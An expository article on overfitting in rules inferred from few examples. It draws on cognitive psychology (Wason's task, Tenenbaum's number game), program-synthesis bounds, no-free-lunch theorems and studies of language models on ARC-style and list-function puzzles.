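# Overfitting in rules proposed from few examples, in people and in language models

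## How a rule can fit every shown case and still be wrong

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from particular examples. People do it when they continue a number series, and a spreadsheet does it when it completes a column after the user has typed two or three entries. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1950s, and computer scientists have built systems for it, which they call programming by example. In recent years, researchers have given many of the same tasks to large language models. These are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The examples are usually few, and a rule that fits all of them can still give a wrong output for the next input. A learner who adopts such a rule has overfitted.

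### Two pairs of numbers

Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, illustrate the problem with two input-output pairs (2 → 4 and 3 → 9). They start from a faulty program that adds the input to itself, which gives the right output for 2 but returns 6 for 3. The intended repair is to multiply the input by itself. A poor repair tool could instead produce a program that returns 4 for 2 and 9 for 3, and does nothing else. The straight line 5x − 6 also fits both pairs.

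| Rule | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 | 6 (wrong) | 8 |
| x² | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 5x − 6 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| List of the two pairs | 4 | 9 | no answer |

The rules x² and 5x − 6 agree only at x = 2 and x = 3, the two inputs in the examples, because x² − (5x − 6) = (x − 2)(x − 3). Most people would choose x², and they may have good reasons, such as its simplicity, but those reasons don't come from the two examples.

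A *shown case* is an input with its output, or an item with a yes-or-no label, that the learner sees before proposing a rule. A *new case* is an unseen input for which the rule must give the right output. The *target rule* is the rule that produces the outputs, or that the task setter intends, and a *candidate rule*, or hypothesis, is one the learner proposes or considers. Given shown cases (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), a candidate h *fits* when h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. A single miss rules it out, as happens to 2x. A *lookup table* only lists the shown inputs with their outputs, so it always fits.

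*Underdetermination* means that the shown cases fit several rules that disagree on new cases. The psychologist Wason (1960) wrote in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* that "different hypotheses may be compatible with the same data". Rules that differ only in wording do not count. For example, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models*, accept both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) as answers for the series −1, 1, −1, 1. The two formulas agree for every whole number n, so no further term could separate them. *Overfitting* means adopting a rule that fits every shown case but fails on new ones. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) formalised the idea for program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification, and identified conditions under which overfitting must occur.

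Whether a rule overfits depends on the target rule. If the person who chose 2 → 4 and 3 → 9 had 5x − 6 in mind, then x² is the overfitted rule. In a puzzle, the setter chooses the target. When several rules fit a grid puzzle, *ARCANA* (2026) picks the "human-aligned" one and accepts only its output.

Whether a rule that fits every example fails on new cases depends partly on where those cases come from. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) discuss a puzzle whose examples are all three-by-three grids, with one grey cell per row whose position determines the row's colour. One program for generating new cases keeps that format. Another produces wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row by the region containing the grey cell. Both are consistent with the examples, but a solver would have little reason to guess the wider version. When Beger et al. scored models'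 programs across many puzzles on cases from the broader generator, accuracy fell to roughly 3%, though much of that drop is probably due to flaws in the test cases.

### Overfitting without noise

In statistics, overfitting usually refers to data with errors. Suppose someone measures the areas of a dozen squares and records 4.2 for a side of 2, 8.7 for a side of 3, and so on. A winding curve through every recorded point reproduces the measurement errors along with the pattern. A smoother curve that misses each point slightly will likely predict better, so the usual remedy is to accept some misfit.

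Accepting some misfit doesn't help with 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, where both outputs are exact. It would only make 2x acceptable again. The learner needs more cases, or a reason to prefer one fitting rule over another.

The two problems can occur together. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 eight examples of a list transformation and replaced one or two numbers in the outputs of one, two or four of them. GPT-4's performance dropped substantially with a single corrupted example. People also did worse, though their relative drop was smaller. Once an example is corrupted, the target rule no longer fits all the examples, so a learner that requires a perfect fit has to reject it.

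### Too narrow, too broad, partly overlapping

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) compares rules that sort items into members and non-members by looking at the set of items each rule admits. The candidate rule's set can equal the target rule's set, lie inside it, contain it, partly overlap it, or share nothing with it. If at least one shown case is a member, a candidate that fits the shown cases must share at least that case with the target.

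We can compare rules that delete numbers from a list in the same way, by looking at which numbers each rule deletes. In this example, the lists contain whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the target rule is "delete every number above 20". The shown cases are [3, 25, 8] → [3, 8] and [40, 8] → [8]. Every candidate below fits both.

| Difference from the target | Candidate rule | New input | Right output | Candidate's output |
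|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Delete multiples of 5 above 20 | [31, 4] | [4] | [31, 4] |
| Too broad | Delete every two-digit number | [12, 4] | [12, 4] | [4] |
| Partly overlapping | Delete every multiple of 5 | [31, 15] | [15] | [31] |
| Lookup table | The two shown pairs only | [31, 4] | [4] | none |

A lookup table is the narrowest kind of rule, and other rules can gradually become more like one. Qiu and colleagues saw GPT-4 propose "Remove the value 2 from the input list". After an error, it revised the rule to remove 6 if the list contains it and otherwise remove 2. Each such exception makes the rule fit a shown case but does little to help predict the next one.

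Partial overlap can be hard to notice when the examples resemble one another. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023), the target for one task was to remove everything but the third element. GPT-4's rules for it included taking the third element, the middle element, and the third element from the end. On a list of five elements all three give the same result. On a list of seven they give three different ones. (GPT-4's library of rules did attach a much lower confidence to the last two, 0.25 against 1.0.)

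### The tasks researchers use

In the number triples task, the learner is told that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and is told whether each one fits. The rule in Wason's original version was any three numbers in increasing order, so "even numbers rising by two" is too narrow. Researchers now give the same task to language models, as in *Failing to Falsify* (2026). Bertolazzi and colleagues use words instead of numbers, so a model might be given "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to infer the rule "animals".

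Each list-function task pairs input lists of numbers with output lists. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested people on 100 of these tasks in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*. An easy rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly all participants found it within three examples. A hard rule outputs the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements, and about half the participants never found it.

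The best-known collection of coloured-grid puzzles is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. A task typically has two to five pairs of grids that demonstrate a hidden transformation, and the solver must build the output for a further grid cell by cell (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*). ConceptARC is a simpler, related collection in which each puzzle depends on one basic concept, such as inside and outside.

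In string transformation tasks, the learner must write a program that edits text, for instance by splitting a passage into separate words. *SynGuar* (2021) reports that a synthesiser given this word-splitting task produced an overfitted program from two examples and still did so from nine.

A language model receives the shown cases as text; for a grid, each colour becomes a digit. Researchers can ask it for the new output directly, for a rule in words, or for a program. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, use both rules in words and programs on list functions. Their system collects 64 candidate rules in plain English and condenses them to eight. It then writes up to eight Python programs for each rule, runs them on the shown cases, and revises those that fail up to three times. A program that passes every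 shown case is then run on a case the system has not used. Because a computer executes the program, a wrong output can be traced to the rule as written and not to the model's carelessness in following it.

### Four outcomes behind one score

A score on new cases counts only right and wrong answers, so for x = 4, answers of 8 and 14 both count as wrong. But the learner who answered 8 used 2x, which already fails on the shown case 3 → 9, while the learner who answered 14 used 5x − 6, which fits every shown case. Rerunning the rule on the shown cases therefore exposes the error in 2x but can never expose the one in 5x − 6.

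Wrong answers can come far more often from rules that miss a shown case than from rules that fit them all. LeGris and colleagues took wrong answers to ARC puzzles from a dataset of more than 1,700 people and found small programs that reproduced about half of them. Of the reproduced answers, 20.9% came from programs that matched some shown cases but not all. One such program selected the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which works on two examples and fails on the third. Only 1.7% came from programs that matched every shown case and differed on the test grid, and LeGris and colleagues call these "arguably equally valid". The figures are rough because the search covered only programs a few edits away from a correct one, and a program that reproduces an answer may not be the rule the person had in mind. Still, counting every wrong answer as overfitting would probably greatly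 overstate how often people choose a rule that fits every shown case but fails later.

Someone can also find the right rule and still give a wrong answer, for example by settling on x² and then miscalculating 4 × 4. Such mistakes are a substantial source of error for language models. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 state rules for translating made-up commands into sequences of symbols. Every new case came out right in more than 80% of tasks when a conventional parser applied the rules, but in almost none when GPT-4 applied them itself.

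In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they showed ConceptARC puzzles as images to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for 29.2%.

The PotARCin experiments suggest the same about newer models, including GPT-5.4. When a model wrote a correct program for an ARC puzzle but then gave a wrong response in a different exercise on the same puzzle, that response agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time. Each exercise ran in a fresh session, so in some of these cases the model may have inferred a different rule the second time rather than misapplied the first.

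Conversely, an unintended rule can give the right answer. The formula x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits both shown cases and gives 16 for x = 4, so it would pass a test on that input alone. For x = 5 it gives 31 instead of 25. In the ConceptARC study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used an unintended rule on a puzzle that asks for the colour in the middle of a row. It listed the values that occur least often, sorted them by their digit codes and returned the second smallest. This rule matched the demonstrations and gave the correct output, even though the codes are arbitrary labels.

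Beger and colleagues classified the stated rules by hand and found that about 27% of o3's correct grids on text versions of the puzzles came with a rule that was unintended or did not fit the demonstrations. For people the figure was about 7%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the people saw pictures and had no digit codes to exploit, and about 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. But the result for o3 does not depend on the comparison, so one correct grid is still weak evidence that the rule behind it is right.

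Requiring several correct answers per rule is a stricter standard than scoring each answer separately. When Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to give outputs for the made-up commands directly, without stating a rule, it got 61.7% of the individual new cases right but made at least one error in every task.

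## How many rules fit a few examples

Many rules besides x², 5x − 6 and a lookup table fit the pairs 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. The number depends on the examples and on the *rule space*, the set of rules the learner can consider. For some rule spaces, simple arithmetic gives the exact number.

### Yes/no rules

Suppose a hidden rule sorts cards into members and non-members. Each card is large or small, red or blue, striped or plain, and round or square, so there are 2⁴ = 16 kinds of card. A rule classifies each kind as a member or a non-member, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

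Each labelled card settles the answer for one kind only. After five cards of different kinds, eleven of the sixteen kinds are still open, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules fit. With n two-way features and k different cases shown, 2^(2ⁿ − k) rules fit.

Those 2,048 rules split evenly on every kind of card the learner has not seen. For each rule that accepts small, blue, striped, round cards, another rejects them and classifies every other kind the same way, so 1,024 rules accept that kind and 1,024 reject it. Each new kind the learner sees halves the number of remaining rules, but they still split evenly on every unseen kind. After fifteen kinds, two rules remain, and one accepts the sixteenth kind while the other rejects it.

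*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a learner that predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. After the learner has tried six kinds, there are four possible outcomes for the last two. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Its average error on those two kinds, across the four possibilities, is therefore 1/2. A learner that always predicts "tasty" has the same average error, and so does one that predicts the opposite of whatever it has seen.

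*No-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert first published in the 1990s, extend this result to larger problems. They show that if every possible target counts equally, all learners have the same average error on unseen cases.

The main objection is to giving all 65,536 card rules equal weight. Doing so assumes that seen cards are no guide to unseen ones, so learning is bound to fail. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that real problems share a good deal of structure, so the assumption describes them poorly.

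Wolpert answers that people who prefer another weighting should justify it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the example of cross-validation, where a scientist compares several methods on held-back data and keeps the best one. Hardly anyone would keep the worst one, but no formal guarantee supports that preference, so it has to reflect a belief about which targets are likely.

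Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting needs a justification just as much, and that Wolpert gives none. They defend a weaker claim, which needs no weighting, that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. This claim is enough for the card example. Five labels give no reason to prefer one of the 2,048 rules over another, so any preference among them comes from the learner's prior.

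### Formulas

Infinitely many formulas can fit the same few examples. The expression x² + c(x − 2)(x − 3) fits 2 → 4 and 3 → 9 for every value of c, because the added term is zero at both inputs. Setting c = 0 gives x², and c = −1 gives 5x − 6. For x = 4 the output is 16 + 2c, which can be any number. For example, c = 42 gives 100.

A third case fixes c. If the learner sees 4 → 16, c must be 0. But x² + c(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits all three cases for every c, and adding a factor for each new case gives such a family after any number of cases. A learner who allows formulas of any length will therefore always have infinitely many left, while one who allows no power above x² has only one left after three cases.

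### String programs

Programs that edit text fall in between. *SynGuar* reports how many programs remained in its word-splitting task, where the target program takes the first four words of a string and puts commas between them. The programs come from a small language that can extract part of the input, insert fixed text, change letter case, and join pieces.

| Examples seen | Programs that fit | Reduction |
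|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² | |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ | 10²² times |
| 3 | about 10¹² | 10⁸ times |
| 4 | 304,128 | 3 million times |
| 5 | 304,128 | none |
| 6 | 864 | 352 times |
| 7 | 216 | 4 times |
| 8 | 144 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 144 | none |
| 10 | 144 | none |
| 11 | 36 | 4 times |
| 12 | 18 | 2 times |

The first numbers are so large because choices multiply. If a program joins four pieces and each piece can be extracted in 1,000 ways, there are already 1,000⁴ = 10¹² programs. The software stores the alternatives for each piece and multiplies their numbers, so it never has to list every program.

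In the first two examples, the text before the first separator was two characters long, so the synthesiser took the first two characters of the input as the first word. The third example began with a three-letter word, which ruled that out. The fifth example was much like the fourth, with two single-character words at the start, and ruled nothing out.

The counts are upper limits, and two programs that do the same thing in different ways count as two. The last 18 programs could therefore agree on nearly every input or disagree often.

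Across the 16 tasks in this set, the number of rules that fit the examples again fell steeply at first and then slowly. Five examples cut it from 10⁵⁰ to 10⁶ in one task and from 9,700 to 27 in another. After that, randomly drawn examples removed fewer and fewer rules.

Asking a language model to list the alternatives is an unreliable way to count them. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models a top-down view of stacked blocks and asked for structures that would produce it. The view shows which squares hold a stack but not how tall each stack is, so three stacks of up to three blocks each allow 3³ = 27 structures, and three stacks of up to five allow 125.

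The researchers asked for as many structures as existed. When there were 27, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 98.8% of them. When there were 125, every structure it proposed still fitted the view, but it repeated itself and found only 75.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 64.8% and Grok-4 found 79.2%. A model's failure to find more alternatives is therefore weak evidence that no others exist.

### From a count to a number of examples

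We can use the count of 18 remaining programs to calculate how many further examples would probably expose any seriously wrong program, though the count doesn't show how wrong the chosen one might be. The calculation needs two tolerances. The first, ε, is the highest error rate the user will accept. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance of choosing a rule whose error rate is above ε.

Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. On one case drawn at random, a bad rule gives the right output with probability less than 1 − ε. On m cases drawn independently, it gets every one right with probability less than

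(1 − ε)^m.

A rule that is wrong on exactly one case in twenty has a probability of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 of fitting all of three random examples, so three examples would usually not show that it is wrong.

The rule space H may contain many bad rules, though never more than |H|, the number of rules in it. The chance that at least one of them passes all m cases is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is less than

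|H| (1 − ε)^m.

Because 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), this is at most |H| e^(−εm). Requiring that to be less than δ and taking logarithms gives

m > (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many cases, the chance that any bad rule still fits is below δ, so the learner can choose any rule that fits.

*SynGuar* takes the formula from work published in 1987 and sets ε to 0.05 and δ to 0.02. With 18 programs left, ln 18 ≈ 2.89 and ln 50 ≈ 3.91. Their sum, multiplied by 20, is just over 136, so 137 further examples are enough. (Using 0.95^m directly, without the approximation, would reduce this to 133.) The 137 must be fresh because the first twelve were already used to reduce the count to 18, which brings the total to 149.

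Someone who applied the formula after the first example would need about 2,000 more examples, since ln 10⁴² ≈ 96.7. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of programs, it requires only about fifteen times as many examples as it did for 18 programs. Each factor of ten in the number of programs adds about 46 examples. These totals are still far above the two to four examples such tools often work from. On average, *SynGuar* needed 197 examples for its 16 tasks and 357 for a second set of 59.

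With a handful of examples, the formula guarantees nothing. Solved for the error rate, it gives an upper bound of (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/m. For 18 rules and three examples, the bound is 2.27, or 227%, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a learner often needs far fewer. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this on strings of 100 binary digits. The target rule checked whether ten hidden positions contained an odd or even number of ones. Given 100 labelled strings, GPT-5 proposed up to five programs after seeing half of them, and the system kept whichever made the fewest errors on the other half. The chosen program was right on every test string. A version of the formula based on program length guaranteed nothing at 100 or 200 strings. At 1,000 it guaranteed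 an accuracy of only 46.7%, worse than guessing, though the researchers had required near-certainty by setting δ to one in ten billion.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the cases are independent draws from one source, and it limits the error rate only on that source. *SynGuar*'s 16 tasks used random strings of 8 to 16 characters, in which a space was fifteen times as likely as any other character. A guarantee based on those strings does not apply to a column of postal addresses.

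Singhal and colleagues trained neural networks on 200 strings of length 10. The networks learned to handle strings of that length, but their accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, as the strings grew towards length 100.

People who supply examples by hand rarely choose them at random, so the formula usually doesn't cover those examples. A puzzle author may choose three grids that exclude the obvious mistakes, which could be more informative than dozens of random ones. A spreadsheet user may type the first three rows, which happen to look alike.

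Even on inputs from the right source, a program with an error rate below 5% can have a systematic fault. It could mishandle every input that starts with a space, as long as fewer than one input in twenty does.

Textbook versions of the result also assume that the rule space contains the target. The inequality holds without this assumption, but the space may then contain no rule that fits the examples, in which case *SynGuar* returns no program.

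It matters more that the learner fixes the rule space before the further examples arrive. A learner that invents a new kind of rule whenever the old ones fail searches a larger space than the one it counted. *SynGuar*'s second synthesiser has a mild form of this problem because it first tries programs without conditions, then those with one "if", then those with two. To keep the overall guarantee, it allots each stage only a third of δ.

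### Why a richer rule language makes overfitting likelier

Adding new operations to a rule language never removes a rule, so every wrong rule that fitted the examples before still fits, and new wrong rules may fit too. *Overfitting in Synthesis* defines the *potential for overfitting* as the number of expressions that fit the examples but fail the full specification, and proves that it cannot fall when the language grows. A learner that picks at random among the fitting rules will tend to overfit more often as more of them are wrong, but one that tries simple rules first may avoid much of this effect.

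Longer programs also require more examples. Singhal and colleagues note that an alphabet of 128 characters allows about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters. Each additional character multiplies that number by 128, so with ε at 0.05, the formula requires about 97 more examples per character.

Conditions especially increase the number of examples needed, because an "if" lets a program treat an awkward example as an exception. For one target that needed no conditions, *SynGuar* required 213 examples to accept a program without any, around 1,300 to accept a program with one, and around 2,400 to accept a program with two.

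*Overfitting in Synthesis* also proves its own no-free-lunch theorem, for learners that always respond to the same examples in the same way. The 16 kinds of card can illustrate it. Before seeing any card, such a learner has one answer. A first example can be any of the 16 kinds with either label, which adds at most 32 answers. Counting every sequence of up to three examples, the learner can give at most 27,873 different answers. There are 65,536 card rules, so it must miss some, even if a helpful teacher picks the three examples. Another learner could get any one of the missed rules right, for instance by guessing it first.

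At the other extreme, a language that can express only one rule needs no examples, and it is useless for every other target.

The same researchers measured the effect on 180 problems from program verification. The one they describe most fully, fib_19, is a short loop that starts with x = 0 and y = m, where m lies between 0 and n. Each pass adds 1 to x and then, if x is greater than m, adds 1 to y. The loop stops when x reaches n. The tool has to find a condition on the four variables that holds before and after every pass and ensures that y = n at the end. Each round, it proposes a candidate that fits the examples so far, and a checker returns a counterexample if there is one.

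| The rule language allows | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Equality only | failed | |
| Also "greater than" and "less than" | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Also addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Also multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Also multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| All integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

The tool reached the same final condition with the richest language as with multiplication by a constant, and that condition used only equality and comparisons. The extra arithmetic was therefore unnecessary, and it gave the tool more wrong conditions to propose. One intermediate candidate in the richest language included the test x²y > 1, which has no obvious connection with the loop.

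Across the 180 problems, overfitting explained only part of the slowdown. When a richer language made the tool slower, the number of rounds rose in 27% of cases. It stayed the same in 67%, which suggests that in those cases the tool was slower because it had more expressions to search. A poorer language does not always help, as the failure with equality alone shows. The researchers got better results by running several languages in parallel and taking the first solution found.

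### Information per example

The sample-size formula counts examples, but one example may eliminate many more rules than another. Information theory measures this difference in *bits*. If a learner considers all the rules in a set equally likely, one bit of information halves the set. When all the card rules are equally likely, each labelled card supplies exactly one bit, so five cards reduce 65,536 rules to 2,048.

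A yes/no label gives at most one bit of information on average, though a single answer can give more. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them accepts a certain card. A yes identifies the rule and gives the learner ten bits, but the chance of a yes is 1 in 1,024, and a no eliminates only one rule. The average gain is therefore about 0.01 bits. A card that half the rules accept is a far better choice, because either answer gives a full bit.

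The average information that a label gives about the rule cannot exceed the uncertainty about the label. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues instead that one binary label can provide log m bits about which of m hypotheses is correct, however little uncertainty there is about the label. That is true of a lucky answer, but the paper formally states it as an average, and as an average it is wrong. The input may add information of its own. For example, a French sentence followed by a yes suggests that the task has to do with language.

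Unusually informative answers do occur in real data. Chen and colleagues looked at experiments in which biologists disabled one or two of six yeast genes at a time and recorded whether the yeast survived. They listed every logical rule consistent with the results. For one pair of genes, the yeast died only when both were disabled, and that result shortened the list far more than the result for any other pair.

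The one-bit limit also explains a failure in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten hidden positions out of 100, so identifying the right ones takes about 44 bits. Ten labels supply at most ten bits, which should leave around 17 billion choices that fit. Given ten labelled strings, the system found a program that fitted all of them but was right on only 49.3% of the test strings.

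The limit is much higher when an output has many parts. *MADIL* (2025), which describes a system for solving ARC puzzles, encodes a grid by its height, width and the colour of every cell. With ten colours, each cell takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a 10 × 10 grid takes about 332 bits in addition to its dimensions. A 3 × 3 grid takes about 30, and a 30 × 30 grid almost 3,000. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) reports that the median height and width in the original training puzzles are both ten, so a 10 × 10 grid is typical.

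A learner would gain all 332 bits only if it considered every possible colouring equally likely beforehand. In practice, the output often resembles the input, and most candidate rules give the same colours for most cells. If all the remaining rules predict the same grid, the example adds no information. The string examples in *SynGuar* also varied in how much information they gave. The second reduced the number of remaining programs by a factor of 10²², or about 73 bits if all programs are equally likely, while the ninth and tenth gave no information.

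The number of examples alone is therefore a poor guide to how many rules still fit. Three labelled triples in Wason's number task supply at most three bits, enough to distinguish eight rules, whereas three output grids of typical size could distinguish at most 10³⁰⁰.

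## How a learner picks one rule among those that fit

Most people who see 2 → 4 and 3 → 9 predict that 4 will give 16, though the rule 5x − 6 also fits both pairs and gives 14. They must have favoured x² before they saw the pairs, or inferred something from the choice of those two pairs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, separates these two influences.

### Bayes' rule with error-free cases

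For a candidate rule h and shown cases D, Bayes' rule is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the *prior*, the weight the learner gives the rule before seeing any cases. P(D | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these cases if h is the target rule. P(D) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the learner compares two rules. The odds between the two rules after the learner sees the cases are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

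If someone picks the inputs 2 and 3 without regard to the target rule, and the outputs contain no errors, then every rule that fits gives those outputs with probability 1 and every other rule gives them with probability 0. The pair 3 → 9 therefore eliminates 2x, however high its prior was. But x² and 5x − 6 both fit, so their likelihood ratio is 1, and a learner who thought x² twenty times as probable as 5x − 6 beforehand still thinks so afterwards.

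The likelihoods can differ when the target rule affects which cases the learner sees, such as when a teacher shows only items that the rule accepts.

### The size principle

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, studied how people choose among rules that fit the same examples, using a game about numbers up to 100. Eight people saw one or four numbers that fit a hidden rule, then rated how likely each of 30 others was to fit it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. "Even numbers" and "powers of two except 4 and 32" also fit those four examples.

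If the examples are drawn independently and at random from the numbers that the rule accepts, a rule h that accepts |h| numbers gives each example a probability of 1/|h|, and n examples a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. Among rules that fit, those that accept fewer numbers therefore gain probability relative to the others, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*.

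| Rule | Numbers accepted | Probability of 16 | Probability of 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| All numbers up to 100 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

One example favours powers of two over even numbers by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by about 4,800 to 1. (Counting 1 as a power of two lowers the second ratio to about 2,600 to 1.) If the rule were "even numbers", four even numbers chosen at random would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

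Sometimes many rules remain plausible. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 share no obvious property apart from being close together. The range 16–23 contains eight numbers and the range 15–24 contains ten, so the size principle favours the first by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. A Bayesian learner calculates the probability that a new number fits by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that accept it. This probability declines gradually on either side of the examples. People's ratings declined in the same way, and fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond the largest and smallest examples.

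Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 candidate rules, consisting of every range of consecutive numbers and 33 mathematical properties such as "prime" and "multiple of seven". Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. The figure was 74% without the size principle, and only 47% for a learner that always chose the smallest fitting rule. These figures are rough because there were only eight participants. Tenenbaum also chose the candidates to match what people find natural, so they did not include rules like "powers of two except 4 and 32". The model therefore helps to explain how people choose among natural rules, but not which rules they find natural.

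### A random example or a chosen one

The same calculation makes the usual first guess in Wason's number task, even numbers rising by two, look sensible. With whole numbers up to 100, 48 triples fit that rule, from 2, 4, 6 to 96, 98, 100.

| Rule | Triples accepted | Advantage of the narrowest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | 48 | |
| Any numbers rising by two | 96 | 2 to 1 |
| Any three increasing even numbers | 19,600 | about 400 to 1 |
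| Any three increasing numbers | 161,700 | about 3,400 to 1 |

If 2, 4, 6 were drawn at random from the triples that fit the target rule, a learner could start out thinking "increasing numbers" a hundred times as probable as "even numbers rising by two" and still end up favouring the narrower rule by about 34 to 1. This is because a random increasing triple would usually look more like 13, 58, 91.

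But the experimenter picked 2, 4, 6 because it suggests rules narrower than the target. If the experimenter would show that triple under either rule, its likelihood is 1 under both, and the advantage of 3,400 to 1 disappears. The learner has then calculated correctly from a wrong assumption about how the example was chosen.

In *strong sampling*, examples are random draws from the items that the target rule accepts. In *weak sampling*, items are selected independently of the rule, and the learner is then told whether the rule accepts each one. The size principle applies only to strong sampling, because under weak sampling every rule that fits the examples gives the observed labels with probability 1.

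In *When Participants Are Not Misled They Are Not so Bad After All*, Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens changed only where the triple seemed to come from. In the standard version, the experimenter told 29 students that 2, 4, 6 fitted the rule. Another 29 first played with a computerised slot machine that seemed to produce random triples. After learning about the task, they triggered the machine again. The researchers had rigged it to show 2, 4, 6, and the experimenter said that this triple fitted the rule.

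The first rule that students announced was correct for 24% of the standard group and 55% of the slot-machine group. The researchers attribute this difference to people expecting a speaker's example to be relevant and therefore taking its obvious features as clues. The Bayesian account predicts a difference in the same direction, because the machine's triple seemed to come from all triples, so a "yes" to it did not favour any of the rules that fit over the others. But part of the improvement may have come from better testing. Among students who eventually found the rule, the slot-machine group tried an average of 8.15 triples per announcement, compared with 6.11 in the standard group.

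In a second experiment, Van der Henst and colleagues changed how plausible the correct rule, "increasing numbers", seemed. Some students read about a trainee who had met a garage owner's requirement by selling two, four and six cars in successive months. These students were more likely to find the rule than those given the abstract task. In Bayesian terms, the story raised the rule's prior probability, because an employer could well require rising sales, whereas students may expect a psychologist to have a harder rule in mind.

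People don't reliably take into account how examples were sampled. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even then they did not follow it consistently.

### Simplicity as description length

On its own, the size principle favours lookup tables, which only list the examples. The set {2, 8, 16, 64} accepts four numbers and "powers of two" accepts six, so the four examples favour the set by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" describes the same set, so it has the same advantage, and only the prior can count against it.

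A learner can set a prior by giving shorter rules more weight. Suppose each rule is written as a string of zeros and ones, and no string is the beginning of another. A rule whose string has L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves its prior. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, these weights never add up to more than 1, so they can serve as probabilities. A learner that picks the shortest fitting rule, a method called *minimum description length*, therefore picks the fitting rule with the highest prior.

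For example, a learner could give half the prior probability to Tenenbaum's 33 mathematical properties and the other half to the 3,921,225 possible sets of four numbers, with equal shares within each half. "Powers of two" then takes about 6 bits to encode, and the set {2, 8, 16, 64} takes about 23. The prior favours powers of two by about 119,000 to 1, and the size principle favours the set by 5 to 1, so the final odds are about 23,000 to 1 for powers of two.

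### What Occam's theorem guarantees

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler theories are better. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a mathematical version of it in *Occam's razor* (1987). If a method can efficiently find a nearly shortest rule that fits any given set of cases, it is also an efficient learning method, meaning that its rule will probably have a low error rate on new cases from the same source.

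The proof resembles that of the sample-size formula, but it treats rules unequally. Again let δ be the acceptable chance of a misleading result. Instead of dividing δ equally among all the rules, the proof allots δ × 2^(−L) to a rule of L bits. These shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits m random cases then has an error rate of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

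The bound depends on the length of the chosen rule, so the learner can search a very large language and still keep the guarantee if it finds a short rule that fits.

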